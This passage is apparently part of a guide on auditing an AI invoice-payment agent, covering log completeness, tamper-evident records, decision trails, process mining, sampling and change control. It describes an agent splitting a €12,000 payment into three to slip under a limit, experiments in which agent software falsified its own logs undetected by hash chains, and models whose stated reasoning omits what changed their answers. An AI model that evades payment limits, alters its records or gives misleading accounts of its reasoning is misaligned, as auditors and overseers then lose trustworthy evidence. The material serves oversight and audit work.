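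The log also has to include failed attempts and other steps surrounding the successful actions. Suppose the payment system rejects a payment of €12,000, and the agent then releases three of €4,000. A log of completed payments would show three ordinary transactions. If the log also includes the rejected attempt, the auditor can see that the agent may have split the payment to get around a limit. Nian and colleagues find that existing tools rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers as separate phases.

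An empty approval field can mean that nobody approved the payment or that nobody recorded the approval. Marking the start and end of each phase would probably help. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open measurement problem.

### How one missing date makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company has a rule that nobody may pay a supplier within ten days of a change to its bank details unless someone has called the supplier to confirm the change. To check this rule, the auditor needs fields from the records of the change, the call and the payment.

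| Event | Fields |
|---|---|
| Payment | Supplier, account number, date and time |
| Change of bank details | Supplier, new account number, date and time |
| Call | Supplier, number dialled, account number confirmed, date and time |

A program can then find the latest account change before each payment. If the change was made no more than ten days before the payment, the program looks for a call after the change and before the payment that confirmed the new account.

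Suppose the accounting system overwrites the supplier's old account number without storing the date of the change. The agent paid €4,300 on 12 March, and nobody called the supplier. The payment broke the rule if the account number changed on 10 March, but not if it changed in January. An auditor can't determine from the record which happened, because the record would be the same in both cases.

Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every recorded step that could help decide the rule. More log entries wouldn't help unless one of them contained the missing field. They acknowledge that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if the record contains all the fields it requires.

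That definition is a little too strict for this example. If someone called the supplier and confirmed the account before the payment, the payment complied regardless of the date of the change. Other records can also narrow the date. Suppose a backup from 3 March contains the old account number and one from 10 March contains the new one. A payment on 12 March then came between two and nine days after the change, so without a call it broke the rule. A payment on 18 March came between 8 and 15 days after the change, so the auditor still can't tell whether it broke the rule.

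The auditor needs similar care when the date is recorded but the phone log shows no call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up from the same research group, points out that a missing entry proves a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the period. If the phone system lost its March records, she should report the payment as undecidable and the lost records as a separate fault.

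Zhao extends the method from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "we followed the ten-day rule throughout March". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the company and the auditor write down the rule and its version, the payments and period covered, the records needed and who writes each, and how they will decide whether the claim holds. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to show that the records include every payment in March and that each one complied. Zhao illustrates this with invented records and hasn't tested it on a real agent.

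The metric for this dimension can be misleading. A company that can check 19 of its 20 rules scores 95%, even if the missing rule guards against its most expensive fraud. The metric also covers only rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave open which vaguer rules, such as not disclosing information that could identify a customer, an auditor could ever check using a record.

### Tracing a payment back to what caused it

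After reading an email, the agent used the service account to call the payment system, which ordered the bank to make the €4,300 payment. To trace the payment back to the email, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in the records of every step, such as the invoice's internal number. Otherwise she has to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable when several payments look alike.

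Software that checks an agent's calls usually records what made each call, but much less about what led to it. Nian and colleagues don't know how to record the whole chain of events behind a call without requiring every product to use the same log format. They also leave open the minimum information that a "skill" (a package of instructions or code that an agent loads during a run) must carry about its origin to be traceable.

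If the logs are gone, the text that agents produced may still contain some information about causes. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. The method's result without identifiers is hard to interpret, because guessing one of four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

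The researchers tested accidental damage to the text but not deliberate attempts to destroy the pattern. The method also can't check a rule or restore a missing date. It would add very little for the invoice company, which has one agent and a bank statement.

### What a tamper-proof log leaves out

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a log.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
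|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change breaks the chain |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the entries without relying on the original system |

A company can sign last year's log today, but the signature won't show whether anyone changed the log before then.

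Even level 3 protects only what the software wrote, whether or not it is accurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's software falsify its own log during 28 runs. The software left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

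Logs can also lose information without interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three at once, the software rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs indicated that calls were missing.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

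A second record worked much better. The researchers had a separate program store everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, along with every process and file change on the machine. They compared this record with the agent's log in both directions. Using comparison rules fixed beforehand, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The agents were doing coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not apply to work such as processing a month of invoices. The researchers also had language models examine sixteen agent frameworks, and the models found that in all of them the only record came from the agent's own software. People didn't recheck this particular finding.

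The invoice company already has a second record of its payments, the statement written by its bank. An auditor can look for each payment in the agent's log on the statement, to find payments that the log wrongly reports as made. The auditor can then look for each payment on the statement in the agent's and the clerk's logs, to find payments missing from both. If the agent shares its service account with other programs, though, an extra payment on the statement doesn't prove that the agent made it.

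Approvals need a second record too. Zhao describes an agent whose chat window logged a user's confirmation, while the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The confirmation showed only that someone had clicked under that user's account. Zhao recommends that a system outside the agent's control record each approval with the details it covers. At the invoice company, the payment system could store the clerk's approval with the amount and the account number. If the account number changed afterwards, the approval would no longer match the payment.

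### What existing software records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. A company that uses them can change its monitoring software without translating its old logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires each entry for an agent run to name the operation and the model provider. The entry should also identify the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the model when these are available. Recording the content of the conversation and the agent's instructions is optional and off by default.

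With the default settings, an engineer may therefore be able to show that the agent called a certain model at 10:02, but not which email it had read. OpenTelemetry designed these names for software in general, so the company has to add business details itself, such as the date of a bank-detail change. The names may also change, so it would be sensible to note their version in the log. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they were still in development with no official release on 21 August.

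It isn't clear how many existing agents fall short of the five dimensions, and nobody can yet predict from an agent's code which ones it will fail. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects with their own tool and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records, and the tool placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence group. When a later version scanned another platform, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because that platform trusts its extensions by design.

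There is better evidence that good records needn't slow an agent down. Aegis, a program from the same group, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected, but wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an invoice agent that makes four calls for each of 9,200 invoices a month would have about 440 calls wrongly stopped each month, a much greater nuisance than the delay. Nobody outside the group has repeated the test, and the group hasn't yet completed an audit across all five dimensions on one system.

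### What the agent used and what the clerk saw

A log of system events might show that the agent passed on an invoice at 10:02, the clerk approved it at 10:04 and the bank paid it at 14:00. An article from TechTarget calls this an audit trail and distinguishes it from a decision trail, which also shows what evidence was available, what the AI did with it, what the reviewer saw, and what she accepted, changed or rejected.

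For the €12,000 invoice that the clerk paid to the wrong account, an audit trail would show her approval and little else. Only a decision trail would show that her screen left out the account number and the date it changed.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an eight-field record that covers much of this. For that invoice, which the agent passes on and the clerk pays, the record might look like this.

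| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pass invoice 20871 to the clerk, with order 5512 as the match |
| Policy check | Above €5,000, approval required, version 7 of the payment rules |
| Human approval | The clerk at 10:04, with a copy of the screen she saw |
| Executed action | €12,000 to the account ending 7731 |
| Effect | Bank confirmation at 14:00 |
| Sources used | Fingerprints of the email, the order and the supplier record |
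| Software | Versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | None, since no other agent was involved |

The log should record proposed and executed actions separately, because a fault between the two steps could change the payment. It should also record each event as it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance against reconstructing the record only at the end of a workflow, and asks whether a log stays complete under real load. The invoice company could check this by sending a month's invoices through a test system in an hour and counting the entries.

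In tests on artificial workloads, the flight recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It also made searching easier. When the researchers looked for events where a safety check had intervened, every result of a search by field was correct, compared with 1.3% of the results of a plain text search.

### Whether the agent's stated reasoning counts as evidence

Many language models produce text about a problem before they choose an action. If the invoice agent paid the wrong account, its log might contain the sentence "The supplier confirmed the new details, so the payment can go ahead." Experts disagree about whether to keep this text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* also lists "model reasoning" among the things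 to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

It is also unclear how well an agent's written reasoning reflects what led to an action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by now, and exam questions differ from tasks such as processing invoices, so the rates may be quite different for a current agent. But the result shows that a sensible explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

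A model's reasoning can also honestly reflect false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to "passed" before it reached the model. The model then worked from the false result, and a second model that examined the records was misled too. A separate record of whether the test program had succeeded exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

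AI tools that read logs for an auditor may make this worse. Dai and colleagues had three models label which of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, and the share labelled as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A summary from such a tool could present "the supplier confirmed" as fact when the only source is the agent.

This text can still give an auditor a lead, just as an agent's explanation after the event can. If it mentions a call, she can search the phone records for one. If it contains "no call found, paying anyway", she has a good reason to examine that payment first. The company should label this text as written by the agent, and no rule should rely on it for a required field. For the ten-day rule, for example, the record of the call has to come from the phone system.

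### A one-page description of the records

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions, one for each dimension and one about missing logs. They intend it mainly for research papers and software products, but a company can fill one in for its own agent and keep it with the agent's register entry.

| Question | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call with its full details, including rejected calls |
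| Which phases does it cover? | Retries, handovers and approvals, but nothing that happens inside the purchasing software |
| Which rules can a program check? | Payment limits and order matching; the ten-day rule only since 1 April, when the accounting system began to store dates of change |
| Which causes can an auditor trace? | From the email to the bank order, but not who really sent the email |
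| What protects the record? | A hash chain, with a nightly copy that the agent's engineer can't change |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The bank statement still shows the payments, but nothing shows the rejected calls |

An auditor can see from the third answer that she can't fully test the ten-day rule for March. The last answer is easy to test by hiding one day's log from a colleague and asking her to reconstruct that day's payments from the remaining records.

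### Privacy and how long to keep the records

An invoice mailbox may contain a freelancer's home address and bank details, or an email that mentions an illness while apologising for a late invoice. A log that stores the model's whole input at every step may contain six copies of the same email.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with this, but they don't establish which privacy measures would leave the evidence good enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing retention, but says this area still needs work.

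The company can start by listing the fields needed to check each of its rules. Checking the ten-day rule requires dates and account numbers, but no email text. An investigator who suspects that a manipulated email misled the agent needs the text too, so it makes sense to store it separately and let fewer people read it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do this by encrypting each event's contents under a separate key and putting only a fingerprint of them in the hash chain. An auditor investigating three events can get the keys to those three alone. This protection depends on cooperation, since anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. The design should also make deletion easier, because the company can delete the encrypted contents of an old event without breaking the chain. Destroying only that event's key wouldn't be enough, because the company could derive it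 again from its master key.

The clerk has privacy interests too. A record of what she saw and when she approved it also shows how long she spent on each of her 800 invoices. A manager could use this to rank employees, which has little to do with auditing the agent. The company should decide who may see these times and tell the clerk before it starts recording them.

Retention periods can differ in the same way. The ones below are examples, and the law or a contract may require others.

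| Record | Keep for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, changes of bank details, calls and approvals | As long as the accounting records | Checking rules and settling disputes |
| Emails and documents the agent received | 13 months | Covering one annual audit |
| The agent's stated reasoning | 90 days | Finding leads after an incident |
| Anything under investigation | Until the investigation ends | Preserving evidence |

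Shorter retention periods protect more people but leave auditors with less evidence. If the company discovers a fraud after 14 months, the auditor can still show that the payment broke the ten-day rule, but probably can't show which email led the agent to make it.

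## Carrying out the audit and repeating it after changes

In May, the invoice company's internal auditor starts auditing its April payments to suppliers. She has the map of the agent, its log, the accounting records and the bank statement. She will settle the scope, take her criteria from the map, test whether the controls are well designed and whether they worked, write up her findings, and return later to check what the company has done about them. Auditors follow much the same sequence when people do the work.

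Professional bodies have only begun to adapt auditing to agents. *Agentic AI* (2026), a June webinar from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), told auditors that it wasn't too early to think about agents, even if their plan for the year didn't include any. The IIA also has a general framework for auditing AI, with a simple checklist for a first assessment. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes newer questionnaires for management, the audit committee and the board.

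Two longer documents are more useful for planning an audit. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) extends an internal control framework that many companies already use. COSO is a committee of five accounting and auditing associations, including the IIA. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues, contains a work programme written for the Spanish institute that pairs control objectives with audit procedures. It covers AI models in general, so parts of it fit agents poorly. Neither document includes measurements of whether auditing this way finds more faults.

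### Scope and criteria

The auditor examines the whole payment process for April, including purchasing and the clerk, because an audit of the agent alone would miss an account number that purchasing staff had entered incorrectly. She also notes that the engineer replaced version 7 of the agent's instructions with version 8 on 18 April, since the agent may have behaved differently after the change. She counts the invoices using the mailbox and the bank statement, so that the audit also covers invoices missing from the agent's log.

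COSO sorts uses of generative AI into eight types and suggests controls for each. This agent belongs to at least two types, because it processes transactions and carries out a task of several steps by itself. An auditor who used only the suggestions for transaction processing would look at posting limits and exceptions, but might not ask whether anyone had tested how the agent decides which invoices go to the clerk.

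The auditor then turns the permitted actions and assigned tasks on the map into statements that she can test:

- The agent finds a purchase order before it posts an invoice.
- Nobody pays a supplier within ten days of a change to its bank details unless someone has confirmed the change by phone.
- The agent pays no invoice above €5,000 and none twice.
- Every invoice leads to a payment or a handover to the clerk within two working days.

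The map has no rule for which order the agent may choose when the number on the invoice is wrong. The auditor reports the missing rule to the head of accounts payable, who is responsible for the agent's postings. She shouldn't make up a rule and then report the agent for breaking it.

### Testing the design, then the operation

A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when working as intended. To judge this, the auditor follows one invoice from the email to the bank and checks what would stop a breach at each step. The payment system rejects a second payment for the same invoice, which is a good design. The requirement that the agent find an order before posting is weakly designed, because it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions and the accounting system accepts entries without an order number. How well the agent behaved in April doesn't affect this judgement.

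She then has to find out whether the controls worked throughout the month. Auditors often test an ordinary automated control once and check that nobody changed it during the period, since a fixed program treats the same input the same way. If the payment system enforces the €5,000 limit, a few test calls to that system are enough to show that the limit works, and the change history shows that it was on all month. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions needs evidence from many cases. The phone calls by purchasing staff need evidence from the whole month, including the week when the person who usually makes them was on holiday.

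According to COSO, how much evidence a company should keep about an AI system depends on whether management relies on it. In financial reporting, management relies on a system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. If the clerk approves a large invoice only because the agent found a match, the company is relying on the agent. COSO then expects a record of the prompt, settings and model version, the reason for choosing the sample, and an account of how people resolved exceptions. If the clerk opens the order and repeats the match, the company can keep less evidence about the agent.

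An auditor can do the design test before the agent goes live, when changes are easier to make. Accounting Today's *Internal audit's role in guiding AI responsibly* recommends testing controls at that stage, and Tortosa Illana and colleagues want auditors involved from the beginning. The auditor should still leave the choice of controls to management.

### Rebuilding the flow from the log

Software can sort 10,000 cases, which are too many for anyone to read one by one. Process mining is a set of techniques for reconstructing and analysing a process from its event log. Each log entry must include the case it belongs to, the activity and the time. Dumas and colleagues describe several uses, of which three matter most to an auditor. Process discovery maps the actual flow, conformance checking compares it with the specified flow, and variant analysis compares how the process ran in different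 groups of cases, such as those that took different paths.

For the invoice agent, grouping April's cases by path might give this result.

| Path | Cases |
|---|---|
| Find order, post, pay | 8,552 |
| Find order, post, pass to clerk for payment | 800 |
| Find no order, search again, post, pay | 430 |
| Find no order, pass to clerk | 115 |
| Post, find order, pay | 100 |
| Find order, post, pay, try to pay again | 3 |

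Conformance checking lines up the steps of a case with the specified steps and marks the differences. The specification requires the agent to find the order, post the invoice and pay. In 100 cases the agent posted the invoice before looking for the order. The software would mark the order search as a skipped step before the posting and as an extra step after it. In three cases it would mark an extra payment call at the end.

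The comparison is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because often nobody has specified a complete flow. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes the process as emerging from the model's decisions. If the auditor compared every case with the most common path, she would get 1,448 deviations, and most of them would be part of the agent's normal work. A better method is to check for a few required relations between steps, such as "every posting comes after a successful search for an order", and leave the rest of the path open.

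The auditor also has to choose what counts as a case. Suppose a supplier sends three invoices in one email. If the email is the case, the log shows three payments for one case, which looks like an error. If each invoice is a case, each has one payment, as it should. For a payment audit, the invoice is usually the better choice, but then every log entry has to include the invoice number.

### A test with four agents in a coffee shop

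In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tried these techniques on agents that used a language model. The researchers all work at SAP, which sells process-mining software. Existing monitoring products for agents record a lot of data, but they show it to engineers one run at a time, and it lacks the structure that process mining needs. The researchers therefore defined an event model that ordinary process-mining software can read.

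| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A message from the user |
| Agent start and agent finish | When an agent begins and ends its part |
| Model call | The model version, duration, amount of text processed, cost and, where available, the stated reasoning |
| Tool call | The tool and the values the agent gave it |
| Transfer | A handover to another agent |

Their model follows XES, an established standard for event logs, and treats a whole conversation as one case. This assumes that the user doesn't start a second, unrelated request halfway through.

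They tested it on a simulated coffee shop with four GPT-4.1 agents, which took orders, managed stock, made the drinks and handled refunds. Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants and enterprise architects, used the shop for an hour and produced 371 cases. Some contained deliberately induced failures, such as invented facts and endless loops.

Process discovery showed how the agents passed work to one another. For example, the order agent passed work to the stock agent 191 times and to the refund agent 66 times. Conformance checking found cases where the order agent had not calculated the total. It also found that the barista agent had skipped its estimate of the preparation time and then remade an item, a step that didn't belong there. For similar orders, the barista agent estimated the time before preparing the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. Model use cost $9.82 for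 all 371 cases, or less than three cents per case.

The practitioners then spent half an hour with the results on four dashboards and filled in a survey. They most often chose process variants as the most valuable insight (78%), followed by the agents' performance (50%) and compliance (44%). Most thought transparency had improved at least moderately (83%) and found the insights helpful or very helpful (72%). The obstacles to using the method that they named most often were governance and compliance, and the work of connecting it to existing tools.

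The 78% and 83% figures represent 14 and 15 of the 18 participants. The survey measured how useful the method seemed to them. The study did not test whether they had spotted the right violations or would have made better decisions, and 11 of the 18 had little or no experience with AI. It also used only one scenario, built by the researchers, and one model, which is now old. Because the researchers induced failures, the number of skipped steps cannot be used to estimate how often agents skip steps in real companies. Vu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did show that standard software can find a skipped step in an agent's log, a modest but useful result for an auditor with 10,000 cases.

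### When a different path is a breach

In the SAP study, the conformance check counts the skipped time estimate as a violation, while the variant analysis presents it as another way of completing an order. Skipping it is a violation only if the shop requires an estimate before every drink rather than just preferring one, and the log can't show which is the case.

Vu and colleagues argue that variability is normal for agents, and that the field needs theories of how much of it is acceptable. The auditor in the example can settle much of this by asking what the rule protects. In the 430 cases where the agent searched again, no rule forbids the second search, so the path is acceptable, but she still has to check whether the agent found the right orders. In the 100 cases where it posted first, a rule required the check to come before the posting. This is a breach even if every order later proved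 correct, because the accounts contained a debt that nobody had yet checked. It is less serious than a payment to the wrong account, since the company can reverse a posting.

The auditor needs to check the log again for the three attempts to pay twice. In each case, the agent broke a rule, but the payment system rejected the second call and nobody lost money. If the auditor counted every attempt as a control failure, she would criticise a control that worked.

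An audit that looks only at paths can also miss differences between answers. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes 98 runs of a workflow that decides whether to grant access. The mined flow has only three steps, yet the answers fell into very different groups. In 58 runs the agent followed a rule for allowing access, in 37 it apologised and refused, and the other three answers each formed their own group. There were no correct answers on file, so a user had to pick the group that represented the desired result. The three odd answers then counted as negligible. An auditor should probably read those three first, although ignoring them may be fine when the aim is to improve an average result.

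COSO expects companies to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on tolerance ranges for several qualities at once, such as accuracy and data leakage. Tolerances make sense for matching invoices, where even a good clerk makes mistakes, but not for forbidden actions. A 1% tolerance for payments to unconfirmed accounts would have allowed about 90 such payments by the agent in April.

### How many cases to check

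Suppose the auditor had no process-mining software and drew 60 of the 10,000 cases at random. The agent posted too early in 1% of cases, so each case she draws has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that all 60 are clean is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. She would therefore have only a 45% chance of seeing even one breach. In general, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of cases with a breach and n is the size of the sample. To reach 95% with p at 1%, she needs 299 cases.

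If an auditor finds no breach in a sample of 299 cases, she can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 1%. If she finds one, she can't draw that conclusion. To allow for one breach, she would have needed a sample of 473 cases.

A program can do much better than a random sample when the records show whether a rule was followed. It can compare the time of each posting with the time of the successful search for all 10,000 cases in seconds, and it finds all 100 breaches. The gain is even larger for rare breaches. Suppose six payments in April went to recently changed accounts without a phone call. A random sample of 299 would have about a 17% chance of including at least one of them, while the program would find all six if the phone log is complete.

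Auditors still need to sample where a check requires judgment, such as whether the agent chose the right order after a second search. Here they can sample only from the 430 cases that took this path. If the agent chose wrongly in 17 of them, a random sample of 60 has about a 93% chance of including at least one of these errors. A random sample of 60 from all 10,000 cases would have about a 10% chance. CPA Practice Advisor's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework* reports that ISACA has updated its guideline on audit sampling to reflect more data-driven methods.

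The formula assumes that the draws are independent. This is close enough to true if she draws cases at random from the whole month, even when the breaches all have the same cause. It fails if she takes cases in blocks. Suppose a bad instruction caused 100 breaches in one afternoon, and she examines every invoice from one randomly chosen working day. She looks at over 400 invoices, more than the 299 she needed, but her chance of picking the day with the breaches is only 1 in 21.

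Grouping by supplier causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose she picks 30 suppliers and checks ten invoices from each. The agent probably treats a supplier's invoices alike, because they have the same layout. To correct for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, her 300 invoices give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Test trials have this weakness too, because 300 copies of one invoice with different amounts show little about how the agent handles a supplier with an unusual form.

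A clean sample from April supports a conclusion about May only if the agent, its instructions and the kind of invoices it handles stay roughly the same.

### Why a rerun may give another result

Tortosa Illana and colleagues suggest that auditors choose a past run at random, perform it again independently and compare the outputs. This works well for a forecasting model that always gives the same answer to the same data. An agent may behave differently the second time for several reasons:

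- A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance.
- Even with the chance element switched off, tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can tip a close choice.
- The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model version.
- The company's data have moved on. In May, the order is closed and the invoice is already in the accounts, so the agent may treat the invoice as a duplicate.

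The auditor can partly recreate the original conditions by restoring April's data in a test system and using the same model and instructions. She should also run the case more than once. If the agent pays in 14 of 20 runs and passes the invoice to the clerk in 6, it handles such invoices inconsistently. If it never pays in 20 runs, the log entry about the original payment could still be right, because the agent might pay in up to about 14% of such runs. The auditor therefore has to use April's records to establish what happened that month.

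Repeated runs are more useful for finding causes. An article for ISACA argues that auditors now have to explain why an action occurred as well as who did it, and suggests logging the alternatives that an agent rejected. An agent's stated reason may be misleading, but an auditor can test it with an experiment. For example, she suspects that the sentence "our bank has already approved this" in a supplier's email led the agent to pay. She runs the case 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 18 times with it and twice without it, the sentence very probably affects the agent's decision.

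Some parts of the process repeat reliably. If the auditor sends the recorded payment call to a test copy of the payment system, the fixed rules will accept or reject it just as they did in April, provided nobody has changed the rules or the data. She can also match the invoice to an order herself and compare her answer with the agent's.

### Findings and follow-up

A finding should state the criterion, what happened, the cause, the consequence and what needs to change. Tortosa Illana and colleagues ask auditors to establish whether a weakness comes from a control's design or its operation, because the two need different repairs. The auditor's results for April might look like this.

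| What she found | Type | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posted 100 invoices before it had found an order | Weak design: nothing outside the instructions enforces the rule | The accounting system refuses entries without an order number |
| Six payments to changed accounts had no phone call | Failure in operation: nobody covered for an absent employee | Purchasing names a deputy, and the payment system holds such payments |
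| No rule covers the choice of another order | Missing criterion | The head of accounts payable writes one |
| The agent tried three times to pay an invoice twice | Control worked | None for the control; the engineer looks into the repeated calls |

Finding the cause of an error deserves more effort with an agent than with a clerk, because an agent may repeat the same mistake in every similar case. COSO lists causes that older audit checklists may lack, including badly written prompts, faulty data retrieval, vendor changes and model changes that bypassed the approval procedure. In the example, according to the log, 4 of the 100 early postings were among the 5,700 invoices handled under version 7 of the instructions (0.07%), and 96 were among the 4,300 handled under version 8 (2.2%). Version 8 added a sentence telling the agent to post invoices promptly. That sentence is the most likely cause,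 though something else may have changed in the same week.

For the follow-up, COSO recommends a log of the issue, its root cause, the corrective action and the results of later tests. A promise to reword the instructions isn't enough to close the finding. The auditor can run the same program on all of June's invoices to see how many early postings remain, and can make a few test calls to check whether the accounting system now refuses entries without an order number.

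She should also look for new problems the repair has caused. An agent that can't post without an order number might enter the number of some other order that fits the amount. The early postings would disappear from the statistics, and wrong matches would take their place. A sample of June's matches would show whether this has happened, but someone has to judge them by hand.

### Changes that call for a new review

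An annual audit suits a process that changes about once a year, but an agent can change at any time, so the company needs a list of changes that require new tests.

| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Trials of every important rule that exists only in the instructions |
| Instructions | The engineer adds a sentence about urgent invoices | Trials of the rules it concerns, and of some that it shouldn't affect |
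| Tool | The agent gets a web browser | The map, the check for dangerous combinations of tools, and the design test |
| Permission | The agent's account belongs to a group that receives a new right | The check of what the agent can really do |
| Process | The warehouse stops recording small deliveries | The criteria and the design test |

COSO advises companies to reassess the risks before such a change affects operations. Companies can do this for their own changes, but for a provider's changes COSO suggests a duty to notify the customer or independent verification. The invoice company could also have a program compare the model version in each log entry with the version in the register and alert the engineer when they differ. This check fails if the provider changes the model without changing its name, so it is also useful to run a fixed set of test invoices every night.

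Conditions around an agent can change even when the agent does not. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, an AI process estimated expenses from past invoices. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process did not detect the change, and an expense was missing from the accounts until someone compared the figures at the end of the month. A list of technical changes would not have included the new billing schedule, so regular monitoring of results is needed to catch such errors.

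The evidence that a new model changes an agent's behaviour is mostly indirect, because it comes from comparing different models and not from following one company's agent through an update. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 records of agents at work from 21 public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. It looked for behaviours that stay stable across tasks and distinguish one model from another. If models have such stable traits, a replacement will probably do the same job differently. Models can differ greatly in how well they follow rules, as they did in Unfinished-Bench. But a minor update may change very little.

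Another of COSO's illustrations shows why the timing of checks matters. A vendor's update to its text-recognition software made an AI tool worse at reading contracts. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. Because the checks were quarterly, the tool could have misread contracts for almost three months before the team found out.

A small test after an update detects only large changes. Suppose the old model breaks a rule in 1% of trials and the new one in 3%. With 300 trials of each, the company would expect about three breaches from the old model and nine from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need roughly 770 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. That is practical if a program can judge the outcomes, but far too much work for the clerk. If the clerk would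 have to judge them, the company can instead let the new model prepare invoices for a few weeks without paying them, and compare its proposals with the old model's.

The people who run the process should do the tests, because they need the results before a change goes live. An auditor doesn't need to be involved in every change. When internal audit samples past changes to check their approvals, it can also check that the tests were done before each change went live, and repeat two or three of the tests.

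### Version numbers for the agent's instructions

In older automation, flowcharts and program code define the rules of a process, and companies usually control changes to both. Vu and colleagues argue that prompts increasingly serve this purpose, so companies should specify, version and manage them just as rigorously. COSO likewise recommends a version history, an approval procedure and a plan for going back to the previous version.

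For the invoice agent, the record of version 8 might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| In use from | 18 April, 09:00 |
| Change from version 7 | Added: "Post invoices promptly so that suppliers are paid on time" |
| Reason | Two suppliers complained about late payment |
| Written by | Engineer |
| Approved by | Head of accounts payable, 17 April |
| Tests before use | 40 invoices, all paid correctly |
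| Way back | Restore version 7 |

The approval came in time, and the change looks harmless. However, the tests checked only whether the agent paid correctly, not whether it found the order before posting. Even a test of that rule would probably have needed more invoices, because at an early-posting rate of 2.2%, 40 trials have about a 59% chance of showing at least one early posting.

Each log entry should include the version number of the instructions, since the auditor couldn't have compared versions 7 and 8 without it. Tool descriptions, the manual the agent consults and examples of past invoices also need version numbers, because they too end up in the model's input and steer the agent.

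Restoring an old version of an agent's instructions may not restore its old behaviour. If the provider replaced the model in May, for example, nobody has tested version 7 of the instructions with the new model. The company therefore needs to record which model, instructions, tools and access rights were in use together, and keep the old model available for as long as the provider allows. Once the provider withdraws it, going back from version 8 to version 7 is a new change and needs its own tests.

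## Auditing a process shared by several agents or organisations

The invoice agent and the assistant in the company's purchasing software can together create a supplier and pay it. Suppose the finance director requires a person to look at each new supplier before it is paid. The agents can jointly break that rule even though neither does anything forbidden and each could pass its own audit.

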